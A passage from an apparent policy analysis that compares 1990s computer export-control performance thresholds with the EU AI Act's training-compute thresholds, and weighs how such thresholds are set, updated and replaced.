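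On this evidence, the two-bound method is the best way to choose a threshold, but it doesn't require anyone to choose one, so it would need to be paired with a deadline or an expiry date. It also requires information about military uses that the government never managed to assemble in those six years.

Applying it to AI means replacing the bounds. The lower one could be the training compute below which equally capable models are free for anyone to download, and the upper one the least compute that gives a model some dangerous ability. In the 1990s the lower bound did most of the moving. Here the upper bound falls as well. If the lower bound doubles every *a* months and the upper one halves every *b* months, the range closes after

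log₂(*U*/*L*) / (1/*a* + 1/*b*) months

If the upper bound is ten times the lower bound, and the lower bound doubles every year, the range would last 40 months without algorithmic progress. It would last only 16 months if better algorithms halved the compute requirement every eight months. The yearly doubling is an assumption, since nobody has measured this lower bound, but the method would clearly need updating more often for AI than for computers.

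### Do duties at home need the same thresholds?

One reasonable objection to this comparison is that an export control fails if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, while a duty to evaluate a model and report incidents doesn't depend on scarcity. Even if a hundred companies can train such a model, a regulator can still require all of them to test theirs. The lower bound of controllability, which drove most of the increases in the 1990s, therefore has no exact counterpart in a law of this kind.

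Mistakes in setting AI thresholds are also easier to reverse. The United States could not recall a computer from a Russian weapons laboratory by lowering a threshold, but the Commission can impose duties next year on a model it left alone this year. The exception is a model whose developer has published its weights, the trained values that let anyone run it. Enforcement is simpler as well, because developers count their own training operations and regulators don't have to identify end users abroad.

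The objection is right about where the threshold should be set, but it is weaker on how governments change it. That part of the record involves offices with other priorities, evidence from interested companies, and reports that nobody has to accept, none of which has much to do with exports. An outdated threshold could also waste an AI regulator's time. In 1995, Commerce was reviewing license applications that it almost never denied. A regulator with a few dozen evaluators and a threshold from 2023 could end up doing much the same, and an AI evaluation takes more work than a license application for a workstation.

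### Is compute the wrong trigger?

Others object to the measure itself. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the AI Act's one-dimensional compute thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a product does, regardless of how it is built. Erben and colleagues, who defend the thresholds, concede that the link between compute and ability has weakened as developers rely more on techniques applied after the main training run. They write that compute would no longer work as a trigger if developers stopped training larger models and only improved existing ones, but they saw no sign of that in 2025.

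One alternative to a compute threshold is to count a model's users. The CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study from the Commission's research centre that proposes a model's reach as an indicator of systemic risk. Reach captures harms that come from wide use, but a regulator learns it only after release, and a model that helps with weapons design could be dangerous with very few users. Tests of a model's abilities are closer to what lawmakers care about, but a developer can run them only once the model exists, whereas it can estimate training compute before training starts.

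Export-control officials found most alternatives to MTOPS even less practical and settled on another calculation of theoretical speed. Training compute may well remain a trigger for the same reason.

That would be acceptable if the threshold served only as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* proposes this role, in which models above the threshold get a closer look and other evidence determines what happens next. The EU has the legal basis for this, since the Commission can designate smaller models using criteria such as the number of users and access to tools. But in February 2026 the Commission lowered the priority of its work on the designation criteria, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. Until it returns to that work, the EU will depend more heavily on a threshold from 2023.
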